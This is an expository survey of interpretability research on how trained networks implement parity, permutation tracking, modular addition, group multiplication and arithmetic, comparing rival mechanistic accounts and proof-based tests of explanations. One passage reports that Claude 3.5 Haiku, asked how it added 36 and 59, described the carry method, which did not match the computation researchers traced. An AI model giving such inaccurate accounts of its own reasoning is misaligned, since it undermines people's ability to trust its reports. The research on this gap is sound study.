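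An exact counter for 40-bit strings gives the right remainder for all 41 possible counts of ones, so it is correct on every 40-bit string. It is a legitimate algorithm for parity and takes fewer sequential steps than updating a running bit. The trained transformers appear to have learned only part of it. Their errors on 40-bit strings show that they do not compute parity even at the length they trained on. Errors on longer strings do not show this, because a shortcut can be exact for 40-bit strings and undefined for 41-bit strings.

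Liu and colleagues also found a way to make transformers learn the step-by-step rule. They had the network write down each state and read it back before processing the next symbol, a technique called a scratchpad or chain of thought. The scratchpad alone did not improve performance on longer strings, since a network can ignore what it has written and use the same shortcut. Networks that combined the scratchpad with a bias towards attending to nearby positions handled both unusual counts and longer strings. However, they must take T steps in sequence, which the shortcut avoids.

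### Two algorithms for tracking permutations

Parity has too little structure to reveal much about how a network combines steps. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied permutations of three and five objects instead. They trained language models to give the arrangement after each permutation in a sequence of 100. Most of the models started from Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on ordinary text. They then compared the models' activations with what four candidate algorithms would produce.

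Their main patching experiment uses two sequences that differ only in the first permutation. The researchers run the model on the second sequence and, at one layer, replace the activations at all positions up to some point with those from the first sequence. If the final answer changes to that of the first sequence, the replaced positions still held the information about the first permutation. If it doesn't change, that information had already moved to later positions. They also train linear probes to read from each layer either the current arrangement or only its parity (whether the permutation is even or odd).

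| Algorithm | How it works | Expected patching result | Expected probing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one permutation per layer, from left to right | The stretch to overwrite grows by one position per layer | Each layer adds one readable arrangement |
| Parallel | Computes every arrangement in a fixed number of layers | Overwriting works up to a fixed layer and has no effect after it | All arrangements and their parities become readable by a fixed layer |
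| Associative | Combines neighbouring stretches, as in the example with the cups | The stretch to overwrite roughly doubles with each layer | The number of readable arrangements doubles with each layer |
| Parity-associative | Finds the parity in early layers, then works out the rest associatively | Same as associative if the two answers have the same parity; otherwise, overwriting in the middle layers gives an answer with the wrong parity | Parity becomes readable early, and full arrangements follow as in the associative algorithm |

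With both three and five objects, some models matched the associative pattern and others matched the parity-associative one. Patching and probing always agreed on which pattern a model matched. The parity-associative models also had attention heads that attended almost exclusively to odd permutations, which a network must do to count them. In one such model for three objects, the clearest of these heads favoured odd permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths examined. No head in the corresponding associative model did so at more than 3%.

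Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential algorithm, so these models had perfect or near-perfect accuracy at the trained lengths without following the rule's steps. They did not find the parallel algorithm either, even though permutations of three objects are solvable and a constant number of layers would be enough. A model that uses one of the algorithms tested, such as the associative algorithm, must show the pattern expected of it, but a different mechanism could produce the same pattern.

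Chance partly determines which algorithm a model learns. In some cases, two training runs that differed only in the order of the examples produced different algorithms. Models with the GPT-2 design split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they were pretrained on text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference.

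An intermediate training task could also determine which algorithm a model learned. Models that first learned to predict parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Li and colleagues also generated artificial documents in which the "words" were permutations and each document used some more often than others, just as real documents on different topics use different words. Randomly initialised models that first learned to predict the next word in these documents always learned the associative algorithm. Training on documents without this pattern had no effect on which algorithm models learned.

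The two kinds of model behave alike on sequences of the length they trained on, but differ on longer ones. Accuracy drops abruptly beyond some length in both, though associative models generally stay accurate on longer sequences. Parity-associative models can still track parity on sequences too long for them to track the full arrangement, whereas associative models lose both at about the same length. When first trained on sequences of 25 permutations, associative models could already handle 50, but parity-associative models could not. Parity-associative models seem to fail at the step that combines everything other than parity, which Li and colleagues suspect relies on memorised cases.

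### When only the easy part is learned

A transformer can also learn only something like the parity half of this algorithm. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained transformers on sequences drawn from many different groups. One such group, the 12 even permutations of four objects, divides into three classes of four. The class of the final result depends only on how often each permutation occurred, not on their order. Beyond the first 16 positions, a four-layer transformer predicted the correct class 99.96% of the time but the correct permutation only 24.98% of the time, about what it would get by guessing among the four permutations in the class.

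Class size also predicted accuracy on other groups. The 24 permutations of four objects form two classes, 12 even and 12 odd, and a transformer that got the class right gave the exact permutation about one time in 12. Shuffling the earlier inputs barely changed the predictions. Zhang and Li prove that, on random inputs from a finite group, the best possible accuracy without any information about order approaches one divided by the class size as the input gets longer. Even after five million training updates, accuracy on the exact permutation stayed above 75% only up to the ninth position. Most of these transformers had three or four layers, whereas Liu and colleagues needed 13 for the same group, so the result does not show that deeper transformers would fail at the same point.

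Recurrent networks of similar size learned differently. On the even permutations of five objects, all six networks first tracked groups of three possible states and then reached near-perfect accuracy, although one later lost it. Which group of three a sequence leads to depends on the order of its symbols. During the earlier stage, Zhang and Li copied a small part of a network's activations from one sequence into another. Over the next 50 positions, 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions matched the copied state as updated by the new inputs. This is good evidence that the networks carry a state forward and update it with each symbol.

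### Sharing one method across lengths

A rule that applies the same step repeatedly works at every length, so examples of one length should help a network learn the others. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured this with a "sharing factor" in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*. They found the smallest number of examples a network needed to learn each length separately, added these numbers, and divided the total by the number it needed to learn all the lengths together. A factor well above 1 means the lengths share a method, while a factor around 1 suggests a separate solution for each.

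On addition modulo 5, transformers had factors of about 1 or less in every format. The lowest was 0.28, when the network wrote out the running totals after reading the whole input. In that format, training on all lengths together took more data than training on each length separately. Recurrent networks had factors far above 1 except in that same format, which requires them to remember the whole input. The factor is only indirect evidence about a network's internal method, but high factors coincided with success on longer sequences and low factors with failure.

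Giving transformers a way to build on earlier results can restore step-by-step computation. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to write the running product after each element of a sequence. These models solved every length tested from 8 to 128. Without the written steps, accuracy collapsed once the input became too long for the number of layers, though deeper networks could handle longer inputs. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes a connection inside the network that passes computation from each position to the next. On sequences of 256 swaps of five objects, eight times the training length, this connection raised accuracy on the final arrangement from 0.85% to 97.30%.

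Recurrence does not guarantee an exact method either. In *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), no transformer was exact on any S₅ sequence of 100 or more permutations. An LSTM's accuracy on S₅ also fell, from 99.9% at length 40 to 85.8% at length 1,000, though the LSTM stayed exact on smaller groups. This decline would result if the network had learned the right step only approximately and its errors built up as it repeated the step.

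## Modular addition and group multiplication: rival accounts of the same networks

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers below a modulus *p* and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by *p*. With modulus 12, 10 + 7 is 5, as on a clock face. With modulus 59, there are only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can test them all. A network that answers every one correctly computes the same function as modular addition, and the only open question is which algorithm it uses. Researchers have examined these networks in great detail and still disagree about the answer.

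The disagreement mixes two questions: whether networks trained on the same task use different algorithms, and whether a single network fits several descriptions. Two teams can describe the same networks differently even if the networks all use the same algorithm.

### Adding angles

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed small transformers trained on addition modulo 113 and described an algorithm that later work calls the Clock. It places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The network's embedding of *a*, the list of numbers that stands for *a* inside the network, then contains the coordinates (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). The next step multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs:

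cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

The result is the point at the sum of the two angles. The network then gives each candidate answer *c* a score, called a logit, and outputs the candidate with the highest. In the Clock the logit is

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer, because a full turn of the circle makes no difference.

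With modulus 12 and *k* = 1, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart. For 2 + 3, the inputs are at 60° and 90°, with coordinates (0.5, 0.87) and (0, 1). The two formulas give (−0.87, 0.5), the point at 150°, which is the position of 5. For 10 + 7, the inputs are at 300° and 210°, and the formulas again give (−0.87, 0.5). Every pair with the same sum modulo 12 gives the same point.

The Clock has to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's. Attention can do this because it multiplies the information at each position by weights that depend on the input.

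### Averaging points

To see what happens without that kind of attention, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two versions of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had all its attention weights fixed at the same value, so its attention layer could only add the two positions together. Both versions learned the task perfectly, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that the version with fixed attention used a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza.

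The Pizza starts from the same circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

(*E*ₐ + *E*ᵦ)/2 = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

where *E*ₐ and *E*ᵦ are the points for *a* and *b*. All the midpoints for a given answer therefore lie on one line through the centre of the circle, at half the angle of the answer. The network can find the answer by working out which pair of opposite slices of the disc contains the midpoint.

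| | 2 + 3 | 10 + 7 | 1 + 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angles of the inputs | 60° and 90° | 300° and 210° | 30° and 210° |
| Clock: resulting point | 150°, which is 5 | 150°, which is 5 | 240°, which is 8 |
| Pizza: midpoint | (0.25, 0.93), at 75° | (−0.18, −0.68), at 255° | (0, 0), with no angle |
| Pizza: distance from the centre | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Pizza: angle after doubling | 150°, which is 5 | 510°, the same as 150° | None |

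The midpoints for 2 + 3 and 10 + 7 lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides, so doubling their angles gives them the same direction. A network can approximate this doubling without multiplying, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. If the midpoint is (*x*, *y*), the coordinates of the doubled point are approximately |*x*| − |*y*| and (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|)/√2. For 2 + 3 these are −0.68 and 0.35, and for 10 + 7 they are −0.50 and 0.26. Both points lie at about 153°, nearer to the angle for 5 than to the angle for any other number. The network can compute absolute values with ReLU, a common nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

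The Pizza's logits are approximately

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

This is the Clock's formula with an extra factor that depends on the distance between the inputs. The factor is zero for 1 + 7 because the two points lie directly opposite each other, which puts their midpoint at the centre. The midpoints for 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 are also at the centre, but the three sums are 8, 10 and 0, so the midpoint alone is not enough to distinguish them.

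With modulus 59, no two points are exactly opposite, but the factor can still fall to about 0.03. The network makes up for this by using several circles with different frequencies. The three main circles in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite on the circle with frequency 17, but the factor is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44.

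### The evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues used several measurements to distinguish the two algorithms:

| Measurement | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left in the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

The gradient of a logit gives the direction in which a small change to an embedding raises that logit fastest. Gradient symmetricity is the average similarity between the gradients for the two inputs. The Pizza adds the embeddings first, so the same change to either one has the same effect and the similarity is 100%. In the Clock's formula, the gradient for *a* points at the angle *w*(*c* − *b*) and the gradient for *b* at *w*(*c* − *a*). Their similarity is cos *w*(*a* − *b*), which averages zero over all pairs. The network with ordinary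 attention has a symmetricity of 33%, so it does more than add the embeddings, but it doesn't match an exact Clock either.

Distance irrelevance measures how much the logit of the correct answer varies among inputs with the same difference *a* − *b*, relative to its variation over all inputs. The Pizza's extra factor predicts a low value, but a high value is weaker evidence for the Clock. An exact Clock gives every correct answer the same logit, leaving no variation to measure, so the 0.85 reflects variation that the Clock formula does not predict. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in this network, they found that the correct logit depended on *a* + *b*. They suspect that the network carries out the final scoring step imperfectly.

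The researchers isolated circles in the embeddings by removing everything else. With only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% overall and zero at certain distances between the inputs, as the algorithm predicts when the inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle. The network had three main circles and three additional ones, on which numbers nearly opposite each other on a main circle sit close together. With all six circles, it reached 100% accuracy. The accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not vary with the distance between the inputs.

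They also compared both formulas with all 59³ logits of the Pizza network after isolating each of its main circles. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas share a factor, the Clock formula would explain roughly 80% of the variance even in a network that followed the Pizza formula exactly, so the 75% is not partial support for the Clock.

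The weights of a related network without attention provide more direct evidence. Zhong and colleagues followed one circle through 44 hidden units and found that the weighted sum of those units closely matches a cosine of twice the midpoint's angle. The evidence for the Pizza in networks that can only add their inputs is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the Clock in networks with ordinary attention.

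Architecture influences which algorithm a network learns but does not determine it. Zhong and colleagues varied the attention weights continuously from fixed to ordinary and found a fairly sharp change from Pizza-like to Clock-like measurements. The change came at a higher level of attention in wider networks. After several attempts, they also found the Pizza algorithm in a very wide transformer with ordinary attention. Some networks may use both algorithms, on different circles.

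Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks fit neither account. Among those with perfect validation accuracy, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers had embeddings that met their test for circles. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and they left the algorithms unexplained. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) propose that circles form because the output weights settle into a circle first and training then draws the embeddings into the same plane. Clock and Pizza both start from circles, so this theory does not favour either.

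### One algorithm at a more abstract level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways to carry out the same abstract algorithm. They base the algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, if a modulus is a product of factors that share no divisor greater than 1, the remainders for those factors determine the answer. For example, modulus 12 can be split into the factors 3 and 4. The sum 10 + 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the answer must also be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is therefore 5, the only number in both sets.

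Such evenly spaced sets are called cosets. A prime modulus like 59 has no useful factors, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. At frequency 17, for instance, 0, 7 and 14 are neighbours, because 17 × 7 is one more than a multiple of 59. A neuron with that frequency responds when the answer lies in a certain stretch of the circle. Several frequencies together narrow the answer to one number.

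McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus if the frequencies are random. By their formula, five frequencies at modulus 59, or seven at modulus 590, are enough to give at least a 90% chance that the correct logit beats every other by more than a tenth of its own value. In trained networks of several designs, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically, as the theory predicts. With modulus 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that share a factor with 66, for which exact cosets exist.

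This mainly answers whether one network can be described in several ways. McCracken and colleagues compare the abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures. On that view, two networks can share an abstract algorithm even if one computes its steps by Clock and the other by Pizza.

The abstract description excludes fairly little, since any neuron whose response is a wave of the assumed kind acts on approximate cosets, as McCracken and colleagues note in their proof. The prediction that networks learn a logarithmic number of frequencies is more demanding, but networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings are an exception. They learn about *n*/2 frequencies for modulus *n*, far more than log *n*.

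### A challenge to the Clock

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues reject the claim that the networks differ in the way Zhong and colleagues described. They accept that a Clock is possible in theory but conclude that it does not arise in practice.

Their argument starts from the input to a neuron in the first layer after attention. They model this input, before ReLU, as

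cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed angles that training sets for each neuron. If φ = ψ in every neuron of a given frequency, the expression becomes

(cos *wa* + cos *wb*) cos φ − (sin *wa* + sin *wb*) sin φ

The neurons then receive only the sum of the two embeddings, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint, so the possible inputs form a disc. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the neurons together receive all four coordinates separately, and the possible inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring. The Clock requires a circle, because attention should already have combined *a* and *b* into the point at angle *w*(*a* + *b*). A sum of one wave in *a* and one in *b* cannot produce this combination.

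Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on two networks that Zhong's team had published, one as a Pizza and one as a Clock. From each network, they took a group of neurons with the same frequency. Two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in each group, and the two groups formed nearly the same disc.

They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs, according to their appendices, although the main text could mean 703 in total. One design had fixed attention and another had ordinary attention, as in the earlier study. A third added the embeddings directly, and the fourth placed them side by side. For each neuron, the researchers recorded which pair of inputs activated it most. If φ = ψ, this pair should have *a* = *b*. They compared the distributions of these pairs across designs, using a statistical distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance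 was about 0.03 between the two attention designs, and 0.17 to 0.20 between each of them and the side-by-side design.

In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues apply the two older measurements to the new networks, and the results are less one-sided. The two attention designs differed by 0.21 on distance irrelevance and by 0.775 on gradient symmetricity. The researchers call the second difference very strong, but emphasise that individual networks from the two designs overlap on both measurements. Because of this overlap, neither measurement can sort every network correctly, though the designs can still differ on average. The appendices also report that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention carry a term that depends on *a* + *b*, as if attention supplied a weak form of multiplication.

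The new networks used different training settings from the original ones, so only the two published networks provide a direct test of the earlier claim. The remaining 1% of variance could also matter, because a small component can have a large effect on the output. Even so, finding a disc where the Clock requires a circle is strong evidence that the published Clock network mostly adds its embeddings. Networks with fixed and ordinary attention seem to differ in degree rather than use two separate algorithms.

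Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and treat all four designs as variants of one solution. The design that places the embeddings side by side produces a torus, which they count as the same solution because a disc is a flattened torus. But this network doesn't average its inputs, and its logits hardly depend on the distance between them, so it would count as a different algorithm by the standard that separated Clock from Pizza.

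### Composing permutations with matrices

A similar dispute concerns permutations. Given two permutations of five objects, the network must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. The group S₅ contains 120 permutations, so researchers can again check all 14,400 pairs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group and has the Clock as a special case. It relies on representations in the mathematical sense. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

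1. Convert the inputs *a* and *b* to the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(*ab*).
3. Score each candidate *c* by the trace of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ undoes *c* and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries.

If *c* is correct, the product in the third step is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, ρ(*a*) is the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by the angle *wa*. Multiplying two such matrices gives the Clock's formulas for adding angles, and the trace in the third step is 2 cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), twice the Clock's logit.

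For S₅, Chughtai and colleagues found two representations in the one network they examined closely. The sign representation is 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones, and the standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. The traces from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. When the researchers kept only this part of the logits, the network's loss, a measure of its error, fell by 70%. They could also recover the matrices ρ(*ab*) from the hidden activations almost exactly.

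The part that encodes ρ(*ab*) accounted for only 11% of the variance in the neurons for the standard representation, but removing it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

Chughtai and colleagues found the same general pattern in seven groups and two network designs. But the representations the networks used varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The researchers therefore concluded that the networks learned algorithms from the same family, but not always the same algorithm.

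### Composing permutations with cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues trained networks in the same way but came to a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024). They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is just the number 1 or −1. In their account, most neurons test whether the combined permutation belongs to a particular coset, such as the set of permutations that move the object in position 5 to position 1.

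Suppose the permutations rearrange five cards. The first moves the card in position 5 to position *j*, and the second moves the card in position *k* to position 1, so the card from position 5 ends up in position 1 exactly when *j* = *k*. In Stander and colleagues' example, one neuron receives 2*j* − 6 from the first permutation and 6 − 2*k* from the second. The total is 2(*j* − *k*), which is zero only when *j* = *k*. ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so a second neuron with the opposite signs has to cover those cases. If either neuron is active, the card from position 5 does not end up in position 1. Tests for all 25 combinations of starting and final positions identify the permutation. The networks also use other kinds of coset.

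Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the permutations of six objects. More than 99% of the neurons produced more similar values for inputs from the same coset than for inputs in general, and most of these neurons produced almost the same value for every input in a coset. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

They also altered the networks in ways whose effects the coset account clearly predicts. Reversing the sign of both permutations' inputs to the neurons should not matter, because a total of zero stays zero, and accuracy remained at 100%. Reversing the sign of only one should destroy the match, and accuracy fell to 0%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should make each test cleaner, and the loss fell.

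The two accounts are hard to tell apart from the logits. A permutation of five objects can be represented by a 5 × 5 matrix that rearranges coordinates, and the trace of this matrix is the number of objects that the permutation leaves in place. The trace for *ab* followed by the reverse of *c* is therefore the number of objects that *ab* and *c* send to the same position, which is also the number of these cosets that contain both *ab* and *c*. The standard representation removes one direction that no permutation changes, which lowers every trace by 1. So a network that counts shared cosets can have exactly the logits that the matrix algorithm predicts.

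Recovering ρ(*ab*) from the activations doesn't settle whether the network multiplies matrices either, because, as with a probe, a quantity can be readable from a network without being computed by the operation the researcher has in mind. Stander and colleagues prove that functions that are constant on cosets also concentrate on certain representations, so such functions can explain most of the earlier evidence without matrix multiplication. The two teams disagree about how to describe networks with the same design and training, which is not evidence that their networks used different algorithms.

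### A description that combines both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. Their account uses a ρ-set, their term for a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. For the standard representation of S₄, the group of permutations of four objects, the vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron. For S₅, there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

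Each pair of vectors *u* and *v* from the set has its own neuron. Together these neurons give the candidate *z* the score

−Σ *u*ᵀρ(*z*)*v* · ReLU[*u*ᵀρ(*x*)*a* − *a*ᵀρ(*y*)*v*]

where *x* and *y* are the input permutations, the sum runs over all pairs, and *a* is a fixed vector that all the neurons share. The ᵀ marks an inner product, which turns two vectors into a number. In the example with the cards, *a* determines the number that stands for each position.

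The matrices only rearrange the vectors, so relabelling *u* and *v* turns the formula into

−Σ *u*ᵀρ(*x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹)*v* · ReLU[*a*ᵀ(*u* − *v*)]

The score depends only on *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹, which is the identity when *z* is correct. The correct answer therefore gets the same score for every input, and wrong answers that share a value of *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹ also get the same score as each other. This symmetry requires all the pairs and a shared *a*. The coset account does not specify either, because many choices of numbers cancel when the positions match, and some of them also come close to cancelling when the positions do not match.

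A neuron's response to one input has the ρ-set form exactly when it is concentrated on one representation and constant on cosets, the two properties described earlier. The account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the standard representation's smallest ρ-set has five vectors and needs 25 neurons, whereas the other's has ten vectors and needs 100 neurons.

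### Proofs of accuracy as a test of explanations

Agreement with earlier findings does not show that an explanation is complete. Wu and colleagues therefore used a test that Jason Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, which converts an explanation into a proof of the network's accuracy. A verifier program takes the weights and the explanation and returns a lower bound on accuracy, which must be valid even if the explanation is false. One valid verifier always returns 0%, a vacuous bound. Another runs every input, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. A good explanation should let a verifier prove a bound close to the exact accuracy in less time than running every input.

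For the ρ-set explanation, the verifier works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the gap between its correct logit and its highest incorrect one. Because of the symmetry, a single input is enough.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the gap is larger than this limit. The real network must answer these correctly.

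With *m* hidden neurons and a group of size |*G*|, running every input takes time proportional to *m*|*G*|³, while this verifier takes time proportional to *m*|*G*|². On S₅, the verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run all 14,400 inputs.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. The ρ-set verifier gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of them, but the average was 50.4% because most of the others had a bound near zero. On inspection, 45 of these others did not fit the explanation, because either the vector *a* differed between neurons or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The average bound for the remaining 55 networks was 91.7%.

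Networks with the same design, task and training all reached perfect or near-perfect accuracy, but not all of them formed the complete symmetric circuit. Wu and colleagues suspect that the networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum in another way, but they do not claim to understand them. The failed proof attempts revealed this difference. The two properties that earlier teams had identified did not, because all the networks had both.

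Wu and colleagues could not obtain a non-vacuous bound from either earlier explanation alone, and the verifier they built for the coset account returned a bound of 0% for every network. The matrix account does not describe how ReLU carries out the multiplication. The coset account leaves so many details open that the verifier has to make worst-case assumptions about them, and the resulting limit on how far the explanation can differ from the real network is larger than the gap between the logits.

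A vacuous bound does not refute an explanation, because someone has to translate the explanation into a verifier, and a better translation might rely on less pessimistic assumptions. A bound near 100% is much stronger evidence for the explanation, because it requires the real weights to be close to those of the idealised network. But it does not rule out another explanation that gives an equally good bound.

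The interventions by Stander and colleagues provide only weak support for the coset account, even though they succeeded. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which they knew the account could not hold, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. If the interventions had failed, they would have counted strongly against the account.

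## Arithmetic, board games and street maps: many partial rules in place of one

The networks that learned modular addition and permutations each had one task, with few enough possible inputs to check them all. A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and a network trained on game records or taxi routes sees only examples of legal moves. Researchers who look inside such networks often find heuristics, partial rules that are each right on some inputs. The network combines these to cover the rest.

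### Neurons that narrow down an answer

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models released between 2021 and 2024: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and kept only those that the model answered correctly. Most of their analysis concerns the smaller Llama 3, with numbers up to 1,000, which the model processes as single symbols instead of digit by digit.

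Using activation patching, they found a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the feedforward layers compute the answer. To test the circuit, they replaced every activation outside it with its average over all prompts. The circuit kept 96% of the correct answer's logit, measured relative to the highest logit. This measure is a proxy for accuracy, not the percentage of prompts the circuit answered correctly.

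About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the middle and later feedforward layers were enough to keep this score high. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as a range, a remainder or certain digits. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when the first is even, and often pass information to later layers instead of raising the logits of particular answers.

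A few such neurons can together single out an answer. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results from 130 to 160, and a third boosts results ending in 8. 158 is the only result that all three boost, though none of them identifies it alone.

Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as implementing at least one heuristic. They drew up the list of heuristics by looking at neurons, so this figure is weaker evidence than the effect of silencing neurons. Silencing every neuron of one heuristic type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts that heuristic covers, and had less effect on other prompts. The remaining heuristics still supported the right answer. When the researchers silenced neurons from several heuristics that apply to the same prompt, 25 neurons per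 layer were enough to bring Pythia's accuracy close to zero.

Missing heuristics do not seem to explain the errors. In a sample of 100 prompts, the ones Llama 3 got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average than the ones it got right, but the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

### Angles, last digits and rough estimates

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe addition in some of the same models as a single algorithm. Of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They found that the models represent a number by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus its position along a line, a shape they call a helix. In GPT-J, patching in only the helix for one of the inputs had about 86% of the effect of patching in the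 full activation.

Layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, which adds angles, but they could not isolate the operation that does the addition. A table of last digits would put the sum at the same point on the circle with period 10, so finding the circle does not show how the model computed that point.

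In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, adds 36 and 59, and found something like such a table. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. A parallel path combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which does not match what the researchers traced.

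An approximate path and a last-digit path can together produce exact sums. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is closest to the right one. The estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. An estimate of 89 would be closer to 85, so the answer would be wrong by ten.

The heuristic and trigonometric accounts also overlap. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 implements a heuristic, and it also picks out one point on the circle with period 10. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that fit both descriptions. The neurons form clusters, and each cluster computes the sum's remainder for one period. Goodfire, the company behind the research, gives 6 + 8 as an example in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The sum, 14, leaves a remainder of 0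 for period 2 and 4 for periods 5 and 10. These remainders determine only the last digit, so the model needs circles with longer periods for the rest.

The model uses the same neurons for questions about months. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 and converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from this question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model became more likely to answer 14. It also became more likely to answer 114, because the periods of all the circles they found divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

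The conversion back to a month is less reliable than the addition. When the model answered a month question wrongly, the copied activations still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) shows that a test that never went past December would have missed Llama 3.1 8B's errors. The model scored 100% when the starting month's number plus the number of months to add was 12 or less, but 36.3% over all sums up to 96.

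### Quantities that a network represents but does not use

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to convert a number *N* to base *B* and give the digit at position *D*, counting from 0 at the right. The formula is

⌊*N*/*B*ᴰ⌋ mod *B*

where the brackets mean rounding down. For *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, the steps are 16¹ = 16, then 255/16 ≈ 15.94, which rounds down to 15. The remainder of 15 after division by 16 is 15, so the digit is 15.

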